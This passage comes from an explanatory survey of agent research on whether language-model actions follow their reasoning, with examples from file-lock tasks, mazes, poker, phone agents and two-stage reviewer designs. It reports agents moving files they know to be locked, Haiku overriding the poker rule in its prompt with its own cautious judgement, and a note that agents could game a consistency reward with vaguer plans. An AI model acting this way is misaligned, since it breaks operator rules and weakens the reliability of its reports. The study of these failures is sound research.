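
More text before the command might help simply by giving the model more steps of computation. To check, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts and placed different texts where the reasoning would go. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Text before the command | Attempts to move or delete a file | Attempts on a locked file | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
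| None | 43 | 21 | 49% |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning has tokens | 58 | 27 | 47% |
| Reasoning from another episode | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 101 | 32 | 32% |
| The model's own reasoning | 52 | 3 | 6% |

The dots had no effect, so the benefit does not come from length alone. More surprisingly, the table gave the model every fact it needed directly before the command, yet the model still moved files that the table listed as locked. The model also checked less and acted more with the table, as `stat` commands fell from 155 to 18 and moves rose from 79 to 148. Total violations rose, although the rate per attempt fell. A reviewer stage that only summarises the situation would resemble this table, and the result suggests that its summary could lead an agent to act more readily without making it much safer.

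The swap test, which showed earlier that agents will move locked files when given reasoning written for an unlocked version, also measures how much the history affects the decision once the reasoning is in place. The experimenters made 114 pairs of prompts for Qwen3-8B that differed only in the word giving one file's initial lock status. The model wrote its own reasoning for each version. With the matching reasoning, it moved the file in 45 of the unlocked versions and none of the locked ones. With the reasoning swapped, it moved the file in 43 of the locked versions, even though the prompt still gave the correct lock status. When the reasoning was held fixed, changing the history altered the decision in at most two pairs.

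The same thing happened when the lock had flipped once and the model had to work out the current value. In 122 such pairs, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 4 with its own reasoning and in 39 with the reasoning from the other version. Reasoning made Qwen3.5-9B safer here but no more useful. It cut moves of the locked file from 98 to 7 of 303, but the model moved the unlocked file in only 12, about as often as without reasoning (13). Swapping the reasoning between versions changed little.

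In a last variation, the experimenters reversed only the explicit statements of the file's lock, from "locked" to "unlocked" or the reverse, and left the rest of the reasoning unchanged. The model's decision about moving the file changed in only one pair. One edited text from Qwen3.5-9B reads "alpha.log: unlocked (don't touch)", which is contradictory, and the agent still left the file alone. The command seems to depend more on the plan at the end of the reasoning than on the facts listed before it. If reviews work the same way, correcting a wrong date in a review without changing its recommendation would not correct the action.

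### The belief-action gap

The file-lock study compares actions with the true state of the files. *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, by Ayse Sila Okcu and colleagues, instead tests whether actions fit what the model itself appears to know and want. The agent, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, moves through a nine-by-nine maze drawn in text, where it has to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. At every step it sees the whole maze and whether it holds the key, so it doesn't have to rely on memory. The data cover 200 runs with 3,194 decisions. In the comparison without reasoning, the model had to name a direction before writing anything else.

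The gap has two ingredients. The first is an estimate of the model's belief, $\hat q(s)$, which gives a probability to each possible state $s$ (the agent's position, the key and the door). It comes from probes, small classifiers trained to read such facts off the model's internal activations. The second is a value function $g$, inferred from the agent's own choices: states that the agent tends to move towards get higher values. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows from action $a$ in state $s$, the gap for the chosen action $a_t$ is

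$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\big[g(T(s,a_t))\big]$$

The gap is the expected value the agent gives up by not taking the action with the highest expected value under its own belief. Suppose the probes put the agent in cell A with probability 0.8 and in cell B with probability 0.2. Going up is worth 1 from A and 0 from B, and going right is worth 0.3 from A and 0.9 from B. Going up has an expected value of $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$, and going right has $0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.42$. An agent that goes up therefore has a gap of zero, and one that goes right has a gap of $0.8 - 0.42 = 0.38$.

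A second quantity, $I$, measures what the agent would gain from knowing its state for certain. In the example, an agent with that knowledge would go up from A and right from B, for an expected value of 0.98, so $I = 0.98 - 0.8 = 0.18$. The total expected loss from the chosen action is $R + I$, here 0.56.

Okcu and colleagues found that the average gap $R$ fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The decoded state also became less precise. The probes identified the agent's exact cell in 34.8% of held-out cases before reasoning and 13.1% after, and their accuracy on whether the agent held the key fell from 100% to 89.5%. Because $I$ rose from 0.214 to 0.314, the total loss fell by less than $R$ did, from 0.681 to 0.582. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make the action more consistent with the model's beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

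This conclusion is open to doubt, because a more spread-out belief can lower $R$ by itself. Suppose the agent in the example still goes right, but the probabilities change to 0.6 and 0.4. Going up is now worth 0.6 and going right 0.54, so the gap drops from 0.38 to 0.06, while $I$ doubles from 0.18 to 0.36. These changes are in the same directions as in the experiment, even though the agent's action is the same. Restricting the data to steps where every probe was right still gives a fall, from 0.514 to 0.288, but the decoded beliefs became more spread out in those steps as well. The probes also read only the last three tokens before the action, so a position that is harder to decode there may still be available elsewhere in the model.

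The value function is a larger problem. Okcu and colleagues fitted it separately before and after reasoning, and it predicted only 29.2% of held-out actions before and 45.2% after. Guessing among the four directions would get 25%. A value function that predicts the agent's choices better will tend to give a lower $R$, so some of the fall in $R$ could reflect the better fit. The fall remained when they varied how sharply values translate into choices, but they still used separate fits in these checks.

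Some of their evidence doesn't depend on the value function. For three steps where the agent had walked into a wall, they showed the model the same maze and asked whether that direction was blocked. It answered correctly each time. Three hand-picked cases are no basis for estimating how common the problem is, but they resemble the locked files in that the agent had the information and didn't act on it.

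### When the choice settles

In the same study, Okcu and colleagues tracked how the model's choice developed by interrupting its reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions and forcing it to name a direction each time. The probability of the direction it eventually took rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred direction changed six times on average before it settled. The median settling point was 49% of the way through, so in a typical decision about half of the reasoning came after the choice had stopped changing.

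The reasoning text clearly announced a direction in 753 decisions. In all but one of these, the preference had settled before the announcement, typically 523 tokens earlier, so a log of the reasoning records the decision with a delay.

A model may already have made some decisions before it starts reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool. In some cases the probes succeeded before the model had produced any reasoning tokens. When the researchers shifted the model's activations along the direction that encodes the decision, its behaviour flipped in between 7% and 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The model then often justified the new choice in its written reasoning instead of resisting it. A reviewer stage could likewise argue for an action that the model already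 favoured. In the maze, though, the direction the model eventually chose had a probability of about a third at the start, so most of the choice formed after that.

A settled preference is also easy to change. Okcu and colleagues added one sentence to partial reasoning texts, asserting that the model's second-favourite direction was correct. The model switched to that direction every time if the probability of the direction it would eventually have taken was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases even if that probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the preferred direction in 9.6% of cases. They also combined the maze from one decision with reasoning from another, as Mouseli and Moayedi had done with files. The model gave the borrowed reasoning's direction a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and its own original direction 0.13 to 0.17, although the correct maze was in the prompt.

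### What carries over to a separate review

In both studies the reasoning agent writes its reasoning and its action in a single pass, so the reported gains apply as much to ReAct-style agents and built-in thinking as to two-stage agents. A team whose model already thinks before each action most likely has these gains, and neither study measures what a second pass would add. With current models that always think, a team can't start from the no-reasoning condition.

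The swap and transplant tests come closest to the two-stage design, because the model produces an action from a text that was already complete. They suggest that an action stage will mostly follow the review's recommendation. But in these tests, the borrowed text appeared as the model's own reasoning. A review that arrives as a message from another call may influence the model less, and how heavily a model relies on its prompt also depends on its training.

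If reviews do influence actions that much, they need to be up to date. Some designs save money by reviewing once and then letting the action stage take several steps, so the review may be out of date from the second step on. Suppose the online shop's reviewer concludes that the kettle is too old for a refund, and the customer then sends the recall notice for that model. An action stage that reads the old review and answers without reasoning first is in the same position as the Qwen agent that moved 31 newly locked files. It might do better if it also reasoned for itself, but then it would be repeating the reviewer's job. It is safer to write a new review whenever something arrives that could change the facts.

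An action stage is also likely to follow a wrong review, even when it sees the game state too, as Revac's does. In the swap test, the model saw the full history, but that history had almost no effect on its action when the reasoning was held fixed. The models rarely disagreed with the reasoning, but they had not been instructed to check it. An action prompt that asks for a check might work better.

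### Repeated runs vary more, not less

An agent can act in line with the facts more often and still behave differently each time. That variation can come from the reasoning or from the step between reasoning and action, as the identity in the first section shows. The best data on both sources come from agents that operate mobile phones.

In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 3,438 single steps from phone tasks, such as choosing where to tap on a screen. They ran each step 512 times per model, with and without reasoning, and counted taps on the same button as the same decision. For each step, they measured the entropy of the decisions and the share that were correct.

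Reasoning made the decisions more varied. With GUI-Owl-7B, a model specialised in operating screens, the variety of decisions and the probability of the right one both changed noticeably in 699 steps. Decisions became more varied in 570 of these steps, and the right decision also became less likely in 362 of those 570. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B, another specialised model, both measures changed noticeably in 1,334 steps. Decisions became more varied in 1,181 of them, and the right decision also became less likely in 832 of those 1,181. UI-TARS-1.5-7B ran at a temperature of 0.1, where it nearly always picks its most probable token, so loose sampling alone does not explain the extra variety.

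Qu and colleagues then fixed one reasoning text per step and repeated only the action. For most steps, the decisions narrowed to a small range, with a few outliers. So most of the variation came from the model reasoning differently each time, not from the step between reasoning and action. The shop agent likewise refunded the kettle in three runs out of ten because its reviews differed.

Decisions can become more varied as they improve. Reasoning mainly helped on steps the model had usually got wrong without it, and mainly hurt on steps it had usually got right. Agreement between runs is therefore a poor target on its own. If an agent makes the right decision with probability $p$ and otherwise makes the same wrong one, two runs agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5 greatly improves the decisions but lowers agreement from 82% to 50%. Lowering $p$ from 1 to 0.8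 also reduces agreement, from 100% to 68%, but makes the decisions worse. In the phone tasks, the losses outweighed the gains when each step got one attempt, while reasoning came out ahead with eight attempts and credit for any success. That second result doesn't carry over to actions such as paying a refund, where the agent can't try again after a mistake.

Agents were also less consistent with thinking on other tasks. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several tool-using agents and found that two runs of the same task agreed in 90% to 99% of cases without thinking and in 65% to 94% with it.

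*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* rates reasoning models as generally more reliable than others, which seems to suggest the opposite. But that comparison is mostly between different models, since only GPT-5.2 appears at two reasoning settings. The paper's reliability score also counts robustness to rewording and well-judged confidence. On consistency alone, smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. The suggested reason is that a more capable model has more ways to solve a task, which would also fit the phone results.

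Setting the temperature to 0 should make a model always pick its most probable token, but in practice it doesn't make agents repeatable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of programming agents on 500 software problems for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). At temperature 0, the share of problems that an agent solved still varied between full runs, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points, no smaller than at the usual settings. Rounding differences in the hardware and the way servers group requests are enough to change a token, and the runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, also solved only 20.4% of problems instead of 31.4% in one of the two test programs.

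Disagreement between runs can at least be a sign that an answer may be wrong. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran ReAct agents with four models, ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions. The agents reasoned at every step but still took between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per question on average. They answered correctly 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they took at most two different sequences, and 41% to 65% of the time where they took four or more. Some of this gap is due to differences in question difficulty.

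Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most two points. Answering only when all three runs agreed worked much better. Three of the four models got 87% or 88% of those questions right, though the agents left about four in ten questions unanswered. The fourth, Gemini 3 Pro, got only 73% right even when its runs agreed.

A two-stage agent could apply the same filter before an irreversible action by requesting three reviews and acting only if their recommendations match. Mehta compared whole runs, so the benefit for reviews alone is a guess. The filter would also miss errors that recur every time. Between 5.5% and 10% of the questions had a wrong majority answer that the model reached by nearly the same route in all ten runs. Such cases made up 61% of the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent and most accurate of the four models.

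## Does the inconsistency arise in the reasoning or in carrying it out?

In the one experiment that measured both sources of inconsistency in the same models, most of it arose in the reasoning. Poker-playing agents almost always made the move they had announced, but they announced a fair number of moves that contradicted their own stated numbers and rule. Agents that operate phones seem to have more trouble carrying out their plans, though some of that apparent trouble may come from how researchers infer the plans.

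### Two links in one decision

Between an agent's reasoning and its action there is usually a conclusion, such as "refuse the refund". Let $r$ now stand for the reasoning up to that point, $c$ for the conclusion and $a$ for the action:

$$\pi(c, a \mid o, r) = \pi(c \mid o, r)\,\pi(a \mid o, r, c)$$

The online shop's agent can fail at either link. It can note that the kettle is past the 30-day limit and still conclude that a refund is due. Or it can conclude that it should refuse, and then issue the refund. If $g(r)$ is the conclusion that the reasoning supports, then

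$$P(a \neq g(r)) \le P(c \neq g(r)) + P(a \neq c)$$

The sum is an upper limit because two slips can cancel out.

When a review ends with a recommendation, the reviewer stage has already drawn the conclusion, and the action stage only has to carry it out. A separate action stage can then lower $P(a \neq c)$, but it will carry out a bad recommendation unless it also checks the review. Lowering $P(c \neq g(r))$ requires a better review. If the review only lists the evidence, the action stage has to both draw the conclusion and act on it, so both kinds of error can occur in the second call.

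### The poker experiment

For *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Yufeng Wang built a simulator of Texas Hold'em poker with a language model in each of four seats. Poker is convenient because a simple rule gives a reference move for every decision. The rule compares two numbers. *Equity* is the player's chance of winning the pot, which the simulator estimates by playing out the hand 500 times with random cards. *Pot odds* are the price of staying in:

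$$\text{pot odds} = \frac{\text{cost of calling}}{\text{pot} + \text{cost of calling}}$$

A player who must pay 10 chips to compete for a pot of 50 has pot odds of 10/60, or about 0.167, so they need to win one time in six to break even. The rule is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and call otherwise. This rule is cruder than good poker strategy, and Wang uses it only as a fixed standard for comparison.

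Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner, none of which is among today's strongest models, each played 200 hands. One of the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, then a line beginning "DECISION:" with one of the four moves, and then the action in a machine-readable format. In a further run, Haiku and DeepSeek had to write four labelled lines before each action, giving the equity, the pot odds, the rule and the decision. Wang could then check whether the decision followed from the stated numbers and rule, and whether the action matched the decision.

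### How a parser creates mismatches

The measured rate at which actions contradicted conclusions depended heavily on how the software found the conclusion.

| Model | Conclusion taken from free text | Conclusion taken from the decision line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Not measurable | 1.4% |

The free-text parser searched for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last one as the agent's conclusion. If an agent wrote "I should raise, and if they raise again I should fold", and then raised, the parser would record "fold" and count a mismatch. It also found no conclusion in about half of Haiku's responses and a quarter of Flash-Lite's. DeepSeek returns its reasoning in a separate field, so the parser had almost no reasoning to search.

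The Flash-Lite comparison is cleaner than the Haiku one. Its confidence intervals fit a single set of 441 responses under both parsing methods, so about nine in ten of the apparent mismatches were parsing errors. For Haiku, the intervals suggest roughly 200 responses for the free-text figure and 1,900 for the other. That would mean the second figure comes from the labelled run and the prompt changed along with the parser.

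A decision line may also make an agent more consistent, because it gives the model something to copy just before it acts. The mismatch rate for agents that write no such line is therefore still unknown. Developers could use the line to reduce mismatches, since it adds only a few tokens and requires no second call.

### Where the poker agents went wrong

In one logged decision, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and wrote out the rule correctly. Its equity was far above the raising threshold of $0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217$, so the rule implied a raise. Haiku wrote "call" on its decision line and called, explaining that the hand was too marginal to raise against several opponents. The inconsistency was between the rule and the decision, since the action matched the decision. The explanation comes after the decision in the log, so it may be a justification rather than the cause.

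Wang could read the labelled lines in 1,928 of Haiku's 2,032 decisions. Haiku departed from the reference move in 731 of these, and 653 of those had all four lines intact. Of those 653, 247 had an equity estimate off by more than 0.15, 218 had reasonable numbers but a misapplied rule, and 188 were close calls.

Haiku misapplied a rule in 218 of its 1,928 decisions (11.3%), about sixteen times as often as its action contradicted its conclusion (0.7%). The 11.3% is probably an undercount, because it leaves out cases where a misapplied rule happened to produce the reference move. A perfect action stage could have corrected at most 0.7% of Haiku's decisions, while misapplied rules and bad estimates, which a reviewer is meant to prevent, together affected about 24%.

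The difference was much smaller for DeepSeek, at 3.1% against 1.4%. DeepSeek is trained to reason at length before it answers, which might explain why it misapplied the rule less often, but the two models differ in many other ways. Wang also excluded 38% of DeepSeek's responses because they ended before the labelled lines.

Of Haiku's 218 misapplied rules, 99.5% led to a more cautious action than the rule implied, usually a call or fold instead of a raise. Yufeng Wang argues that a model unable to compare two numbers would err in both directions. But raising is the boldest move, so any departure from a rule that implies raising is cautious by definition, and if most hands called for a raise, even random errors would look cautious. The size of the errors is better evidence, because the stated equity was on average 0.19 above the threshold for raising, which is too much for a slip in arithmetic.

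Wang then told some of the agents to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about the quality of the hand. At the same table, agents with the ordinary prompt misapplied rules at a rate of 13.9%, compared with 6.8% for those with the new instruction. Agreement with the reference move rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Adding one sentence to the prompt roughly halved the larger of the two faults without requiring an extra model call.

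This result also suggests that the fault may be disobedience, which is not quite the same as bad reasoning. Haiku copied its rule from the prompt rather than stating one of its own, and a model that does this and then follows its own judgement is disobeying an instruction. In a shop, where the refund policy also comes from the prompt, the distinction matters little to the owner, but it affects the remedy. Clearer instructions about when judgement may override the policy would help with disobedience, but more room to reason might make it worse.

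For two-stage agents, the main limitation is that Wang's agents wrote the conclusion and the action in the same call, a few tokens apart. With separate calls, software may shorten the review between them and drop the recommendation, or the second call may interpret the review differently. The 0.7% includes no such errors, so it doesn't measure how reliably an action stage carries out a review from another call.

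### What a failure taxonomy counts

Multi-agent systems do lose information at handovers. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) describe a navigator agent that finds the fix for a problem but doesn't pass it to the planner. They developed MAST, the failure taxonomy mentioned earlier, by closely reading 150 transcripts. It has 14 kinds of failure, and they used it to label more than 1,600 transcripts from seven frameworks.

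Reasoning-action mismatch accounts for 13.2% of the labelled failures. This figure is not comparable to the poker rates because it is a share of failures, not of decisions. If an agent made 1,000 decisions and had 50 failures, 13.2% of those failures would be about 7 mismatches, or 0.7% of decisions. The agents could therefore still do what they decided nearly every time.

The 13.2% that *Think Locally, Explain Globally* attributes to ReAct is almost certainly Cemri and colleagues' count, because the paper's percentages for the other kinds of failure also match theirs. ReAct may still be the cause, but the figure isn't independent evidence of that.

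MAST's "reasoning-action mismatch" label also mixes failures in reasoning with failures to carry it out. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a later taxonomy for agents that keep private information from each other, lists the label as the nearest equivalent of two of its own categories, "undrawn conclusion" and "asserted capability". An agent that never draws the conclusion its evidence supports has failed in its reasoning, and a separate action stage would not help it.

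Human experts applied the MAST labels consistently, with an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Language models did much worse at assigning them. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores of 14 to 38 out of 100 for several open models. F1 combines the share of a judge's labels that are correct with the share of true labels that it finds. One of the models, GPT-oss-120B, found less than a tenth of the labelled failures. These scores cover all 14 kinds of failure, so the score for mismatches alone could be higher or lower, but a mismatch count from an unchecked model judge is weak evidence.

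### Agents that operate phones

Studies of phone agents do measure mismatches per decision, and their rates are far higher than those in poker. In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared the correct action at each step with the action the agent took and the action its reasoning implied. An *execution gap* is a step where the reasoning implied the correct action but the agent took a wrong one. A *reasoning gap* is a step where the agent took the correct action but its reasoning implied a different one.

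Across six models and three benchmarks, agents failed to carry out a correct conclusion (an execution gap) in 2.3% to 21.8% of steps, and acted correctly despite a wrong conclusion (a reasoning gap) in 2.1% to 10.6%. Execution gaps were more common in 14 of the 18 model-benchmark combinations. Taken at face value, this contradicts the poker result. Larger models had fewer gaps, but Dong and colleagues report that execution gaps stayed above 10% even in the largest, which has 72 billion parameters. That claim is hard to reconcile with their detailed results, which give about 9% for 7-billion-parameter versions on the same benchmark.

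The parsing problem could well affect these figures. To find the action that the reasoning implied, Dong and colleagues had another model, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, read the reasoning and predict the next action. This model also saw the screenshot and the history, because a phrase like "click the confirm button below" means little without the screen. But a model that can see the screen can work out the correct action even when the reasoning is vague. The method then counts the agent's reasoning as correct and its mistake as a failure of execution.

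The evaluator agreed with human annotators in 77% to 94% of cases, after Dong and colleagues removed those on which the annotators disagreed or couldn't decide. GUI-Owl-7B had the largest execution gap, 21.8%, on a benchmark of Chinese apps where the evaluator was wrong about 21% of the time. Because the evaluator's errors can hide gaps as well as create them, the true gap could be larger or smaller. The evaluator, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, was also one of the six models tested, and it had the smallest execution gap on two of the three benchmarks. This may be partly because it was evaluating itself.

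One of their examples shows how strict the matching is. An agent in the New York Times app reasons that it should click the back button in the top left corner, then presses the phone's own back key, which is the benchmark's correct answer. The mismatch counts as a reasoning gap, though either button would normally take the user back.

Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, used fixed rules instead of a model to compare plans with actions. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen3.5-9B's actions matched its plans in 83.7% of the steps that the rules could judge, so about 16% were mismatches. In one, the agent planned to tap a visible plus button but launched the app, and in another it planned to swipe down but swiped up. The measure excludes steps with unclear plans. This avoids some false mismatches, but it also means the 16% may not apply to all steps. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with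 Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) includes unclear plans when it rewards consistency in training, giving them about half the full reward and contradictions less. A model could avoid the lower reward for contradictions by writing vaguer plans.

There is also reason to expect a real difference from poker, because a poker agent that has decided to call only has to repeat one word, while a phone agent that has decided to tap a button still has to find the button's coordinates on the screen. But poor aim doesn't explain every inconsistency, since the agent that launched the app instead of tapping the plus button chose the wrong type of action.

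The training method in *PACT* treats planning and acting on the plan separately. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score to the whole response, so a wrong action also makes the correct plan before it less likely. Cai and colleagues remove that penalty from the plan and train the model to prefer the correct action given the same reasoning. If the plan is wrong but the action is right, they don't train the model to match its action to the plan.

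Consistency rose from 83.7% to 89.7%. The same rules produced both figures, so the improvement is more trustworthy than either figure. Completed tasks rose from 70 to 80 of 116 on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, and from 151 to 163 of 369 on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. Neither gain alone is large enough to rule out chance. The trained agent still writes its plan and its action in one call, so a second call isn't the only way to strengthen the link between them.

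A simpler version of the training suggests that consistency is a poor goal by itself. It taught the model the correct action after any mistake, whether or not its plan had been right. The agent completed one more task on each benchmark, even though its consistency fell to 80.0%.

### When every step is reasonable

An agent can draw the right conclusion at every step, carry it out, and still do badly over a long task. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step reasoning works like a greedy policy, one that always takes the action that looks best now. If $\hat{u}(s, a)$ is a score for how promising action $a$ looks in state $s$, the agent chooses

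$$\pi_{\text{greedy}}(s) = \arg\max_{a} \hat{u}(s, a)$$

Suppose a customer of the online shop bought a red kettle in a sale that has since ended, and now wants the blue one. The agent can cancel the order and place a new one, or ask the warehouse to swap the colour. Cancelling looks like the obvious first step and scores 0.9, while asking the warehouse scores 0.6. The agent cancels, and the customer loses the sale price. None of the agent's actions contradicts the reasoning before it.

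Wang and colleagues prove that the loss from such choices has no upper limit. For any score that ranks one action above another, there is an environment in which the higher-ranked action earns no reward and the other leads to an arbitrarily large one. Keeping several partial plans and ranking them by the same score doesn't solve this, because the best plan can be discarded at the first step. Looking just one step ahead at the actual consequences is enough in some environments where every greedy policy fails.

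In another test of the idea, Llama-3.1-8B had to answer questions by moving through a network of facts one connection at a time. Accuracy fell quickly as the required path got longer, but more slowly when the agent simulated what would follow each move. The first move mattered most. All the strategies did equally well when the experimenters forced a correct first move, and all failed when the forced move was tempting but wrong.

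The argument is weakest in its description of reasoning. The proofs apply to an agent whose score ignores later consequences, but a model can write "if I cancel, the customer loses the sale price" in an ordinary chain of thought. The proofs don't show how often models do this, which would have to be measured. They also use a perfect simulator for lookahead, whereas the shop's agent would have to guess how the warehouse will respond.

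For a two-stage agent, the practical difference is what the reviewer is prompted to do. Wang and colleagues' agent simulates the results of several options, commits to only the next action, and plans again after seeing what happens. A reviewer stage could do a rough version of this by comparing in words where each option leads. If it is prompted only for the best next step, it may well recommend cancelling the order.

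## What should the action stage see, and does it use the review?

An action stage that reads only the review can't act on anything the review leaves out. If it also reads the original observations, it can fill gaps in the review, but it can also ignore the review. Experimental results are mixed on which source has more influence. Small models with no training beyond their release mostly act on the reasoning they are given, while models trained further on agent tasks come to rely more on the rest of the prompt.

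### Two ways to hand over a review

In a full handover, the action stage reads both the observation $o$ and the review $r$. Revac works this way, and so does the design that Cao and colleagues propose. In a review-only handover, it reads just $r$:

$$a \sim \pi_{\text{act}}(a \mid o, r) \qquad \text{or} \qquad a \sim \pi_{\text{act}}(a \mid r)$$

The review-only version is a bottleneck, because everything the action stage learns about the situation has to pass through the review. Mutual information, written $I(x; y)$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If $a$ depends on $o$ only through $r$, then $I(o; a \mid r) = 0$, and therefore

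$$I(o; a) \le I(o; r, a) = I(o; r) + I(o; a \mid r) = I(o; r)$$

The data processing inequality implies that the action cannot contain more information about the situation than the review does, however capable the second model is.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) apply the inequality to agents that pass messages to each other. They also argue that the lowest achievable error rate of an agent with the full context can't be higher than that of an agent with only the message, because the first agent could write the message itself and then follow whatever rule the second uses.

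The inequality also limits what a review can add in a full handover. Unless the reviewer stage calls its own tools, it works only from $o$, so the review contains no evidence about the right action beyond what is in $o$. Any value the review adds must come from the conclusions the reviewer stage draws from $o$.

Suppose the online shop receives 100 refund requests after the 30-day limit, and ten of them are for a recalled kettle that still qualifies for a refund. The reviewer stage notes only that each order is too old. If the action stage sees only these reviews, it can't tell the ten recall cases from the other 90, so the best it can do is refuse all 100 requests and get ten wrong. If a review also omits the order number, the action stage may make one up for its tool call.

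With a full handover, the action stage has the recall notice and the order number. It also has the customer's angry message demanding a refund, and may issue the refund because of that message even though the review correctly recommends refusing.

Which handover is better depends on how often the action stage departs from good reviews and how often it corrects bad ones. Let $q$ be the share of reviews that recommend the right action, $d$ the rate at which the action stage departs from a right recommendation, and $k$ the rate at which it replaces a wrong one with the right action. The full handover then gets

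$$q(1 - d) + (1 - q)k$$

of the decisions right. A review-only stage that always does what the review recommends gets $q$ right, so the full handover is better when $(1-q)k > qd$. With $q = 0.9$, $d = 0.03$ and $k = 0.5$, it gets 92.3% right instead of 90%. If the reviewer improves to $q = 0.98$ and the other rates stay the same, the full handover gets 96.1% right and the review-only version 98%. The better the reviews are, the less there is to gain from letting the action stage overrule them. This comparison assumes that the review contains every detail the action needs, which favours the review-only version.

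### When a shorter context helps

The bottleneck argument compares a message with a context that the agent uses perfectly. According to *PACE* (2026), it applies to real agents only if both designs use the same total number of reasoning tokens and the single agent's reasoning does not get worse as its context grows. Tran and Kiela make the second point themselves. If a model extracts only part of the information in a long context, the inequality no longer guarantees that reading the context is better than reading a good summary of it.

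The experiments used questions that require several facts. With 500 thinking tokens for each design, a single agent averaged 39.0% correct across four models and two benchmarks, and a chain of agents passing messages averaged 37.6%. The single agent did better in five of the eight comparisons, worse in two, and tied in one. These differences are small and come from question answering, so they are weak evidence about actions, but they are consistent with the idea that a handover usually loses information.

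Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, express the trade-off as two penalties. They give a step that fails with probability $\varepsilon$ a penalty of $-\log(1 - \varepsilon)$, so that penalties add up over a task. The attention tax is the extra penalty from working with a long context, and the handoff tax is the penalty from losing information in a summary. Starting afresh from a summary makes the next step more reliable when the attention tax it avoids is larger than the handoff tax.

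In their illustrative example, an agent works through a list of transactions. Its failure rate is about 1% per step with a fresh context and 5% by the 22nd transaction, so the attention tax is about $0.051 - 0.010 = 0.041$. They assume a handoff tax of 0.02, meaning that each handoff loses about 2% of successes. The attention tax is larger by the 22nd transaction, so a handoff is worthwhile at that point. On a real version of the task, with a small open model, they measured both taxes separately and correctly predicted that a chain of agents handling five steps each would beat a single agent in tasks of 20, 50 and 100 steps.

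A shorter handover helps a two-stage agent less than it helps Anchan and Sen's chain. No agent in the chain reads the whole history, but a reviewer stage that writes a new review before every action does. Giving the action stage only the review shortens that stage's context but not the reviewer's, so it can't prevent mistakes that the reviewer makes because the history is long.

A shorter handover may still prevent formatting errors. In a pilot with gpt-oss-20b, Anchan and Sen placed up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before arithmetic problems. The share of wrong numbers rose only from 5.5% with no added text to 6.0% with the most. But the prompt also began by asking the model to end with an answer line in a set format. The model always included this line with the shortest prompts but omitted it with 25.5% of the longest ones, usually after getting the number right. An action stage has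 to write a tool call in an exact format, so it could fail in the same way. Repeating the format instructions at the end of a full handover might solve that problem without hiding anything from the action stage.

Software can also copy exact values, such as the order number and delivery date, and pass them along with the review. Anchan and Sen cite a system that solved a million-step puzzle by passing on the complete position after each move, so almost nothing was lost. This works for a puzzle because the designers know in advance what the state includes. In customer service, they may leave out a detail that matters because nobody thought to include it.

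### BEAGLE, where the action stage is meant to repeat mistakes

*BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) was designed to prevent the action stage from correcting a bad review, although most designers would want it to do so. The system simulates students learning to program, so that researchers can test tutoring software without experimenting on real students. Real beginners often repeat an error because they don't understand its cause, but a language model playing a beginner tends to silently fix the error at once, even when the plan it has just written contains the misunderstanding. This makes the simulated student too competent.

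BEAGLE splits each step between two model calls. The Strategist writes a goal, a mindset and an instruction for what to do next. The Executor turns these into Python code and a short monologue. Other software decides whether the simulated student is planning, trying things out, checking results or reflecting. It also tracks what the student knows and can tell the model that a concept does not exist. When Python's mathematics library was blocked, for instance, the agent approximated the sine of an angle in degrees by dividing the angle by 90.

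Besides the handover, the Executor receives the current code, the student's supposed knowledge, any hints from a tutor and the output of the last run. The software hides error details from both stages while the student is impulsively trying things out, but at other times the Executor has enough information to diagnose the problem itself. It follows the flawed plan because it is prompted to treat the directive as a firm constraint and to carry out the plan rather than solve the problem.

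Wang and colleagues tested the split by comparing it with a version that merged the two roles into one call. They ran each version 50 times on a programming task, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and up to 30 steps per run, and measured how often errors recurred. A language model calibrated against human raters also rated the realism of each run from 1 to 3.

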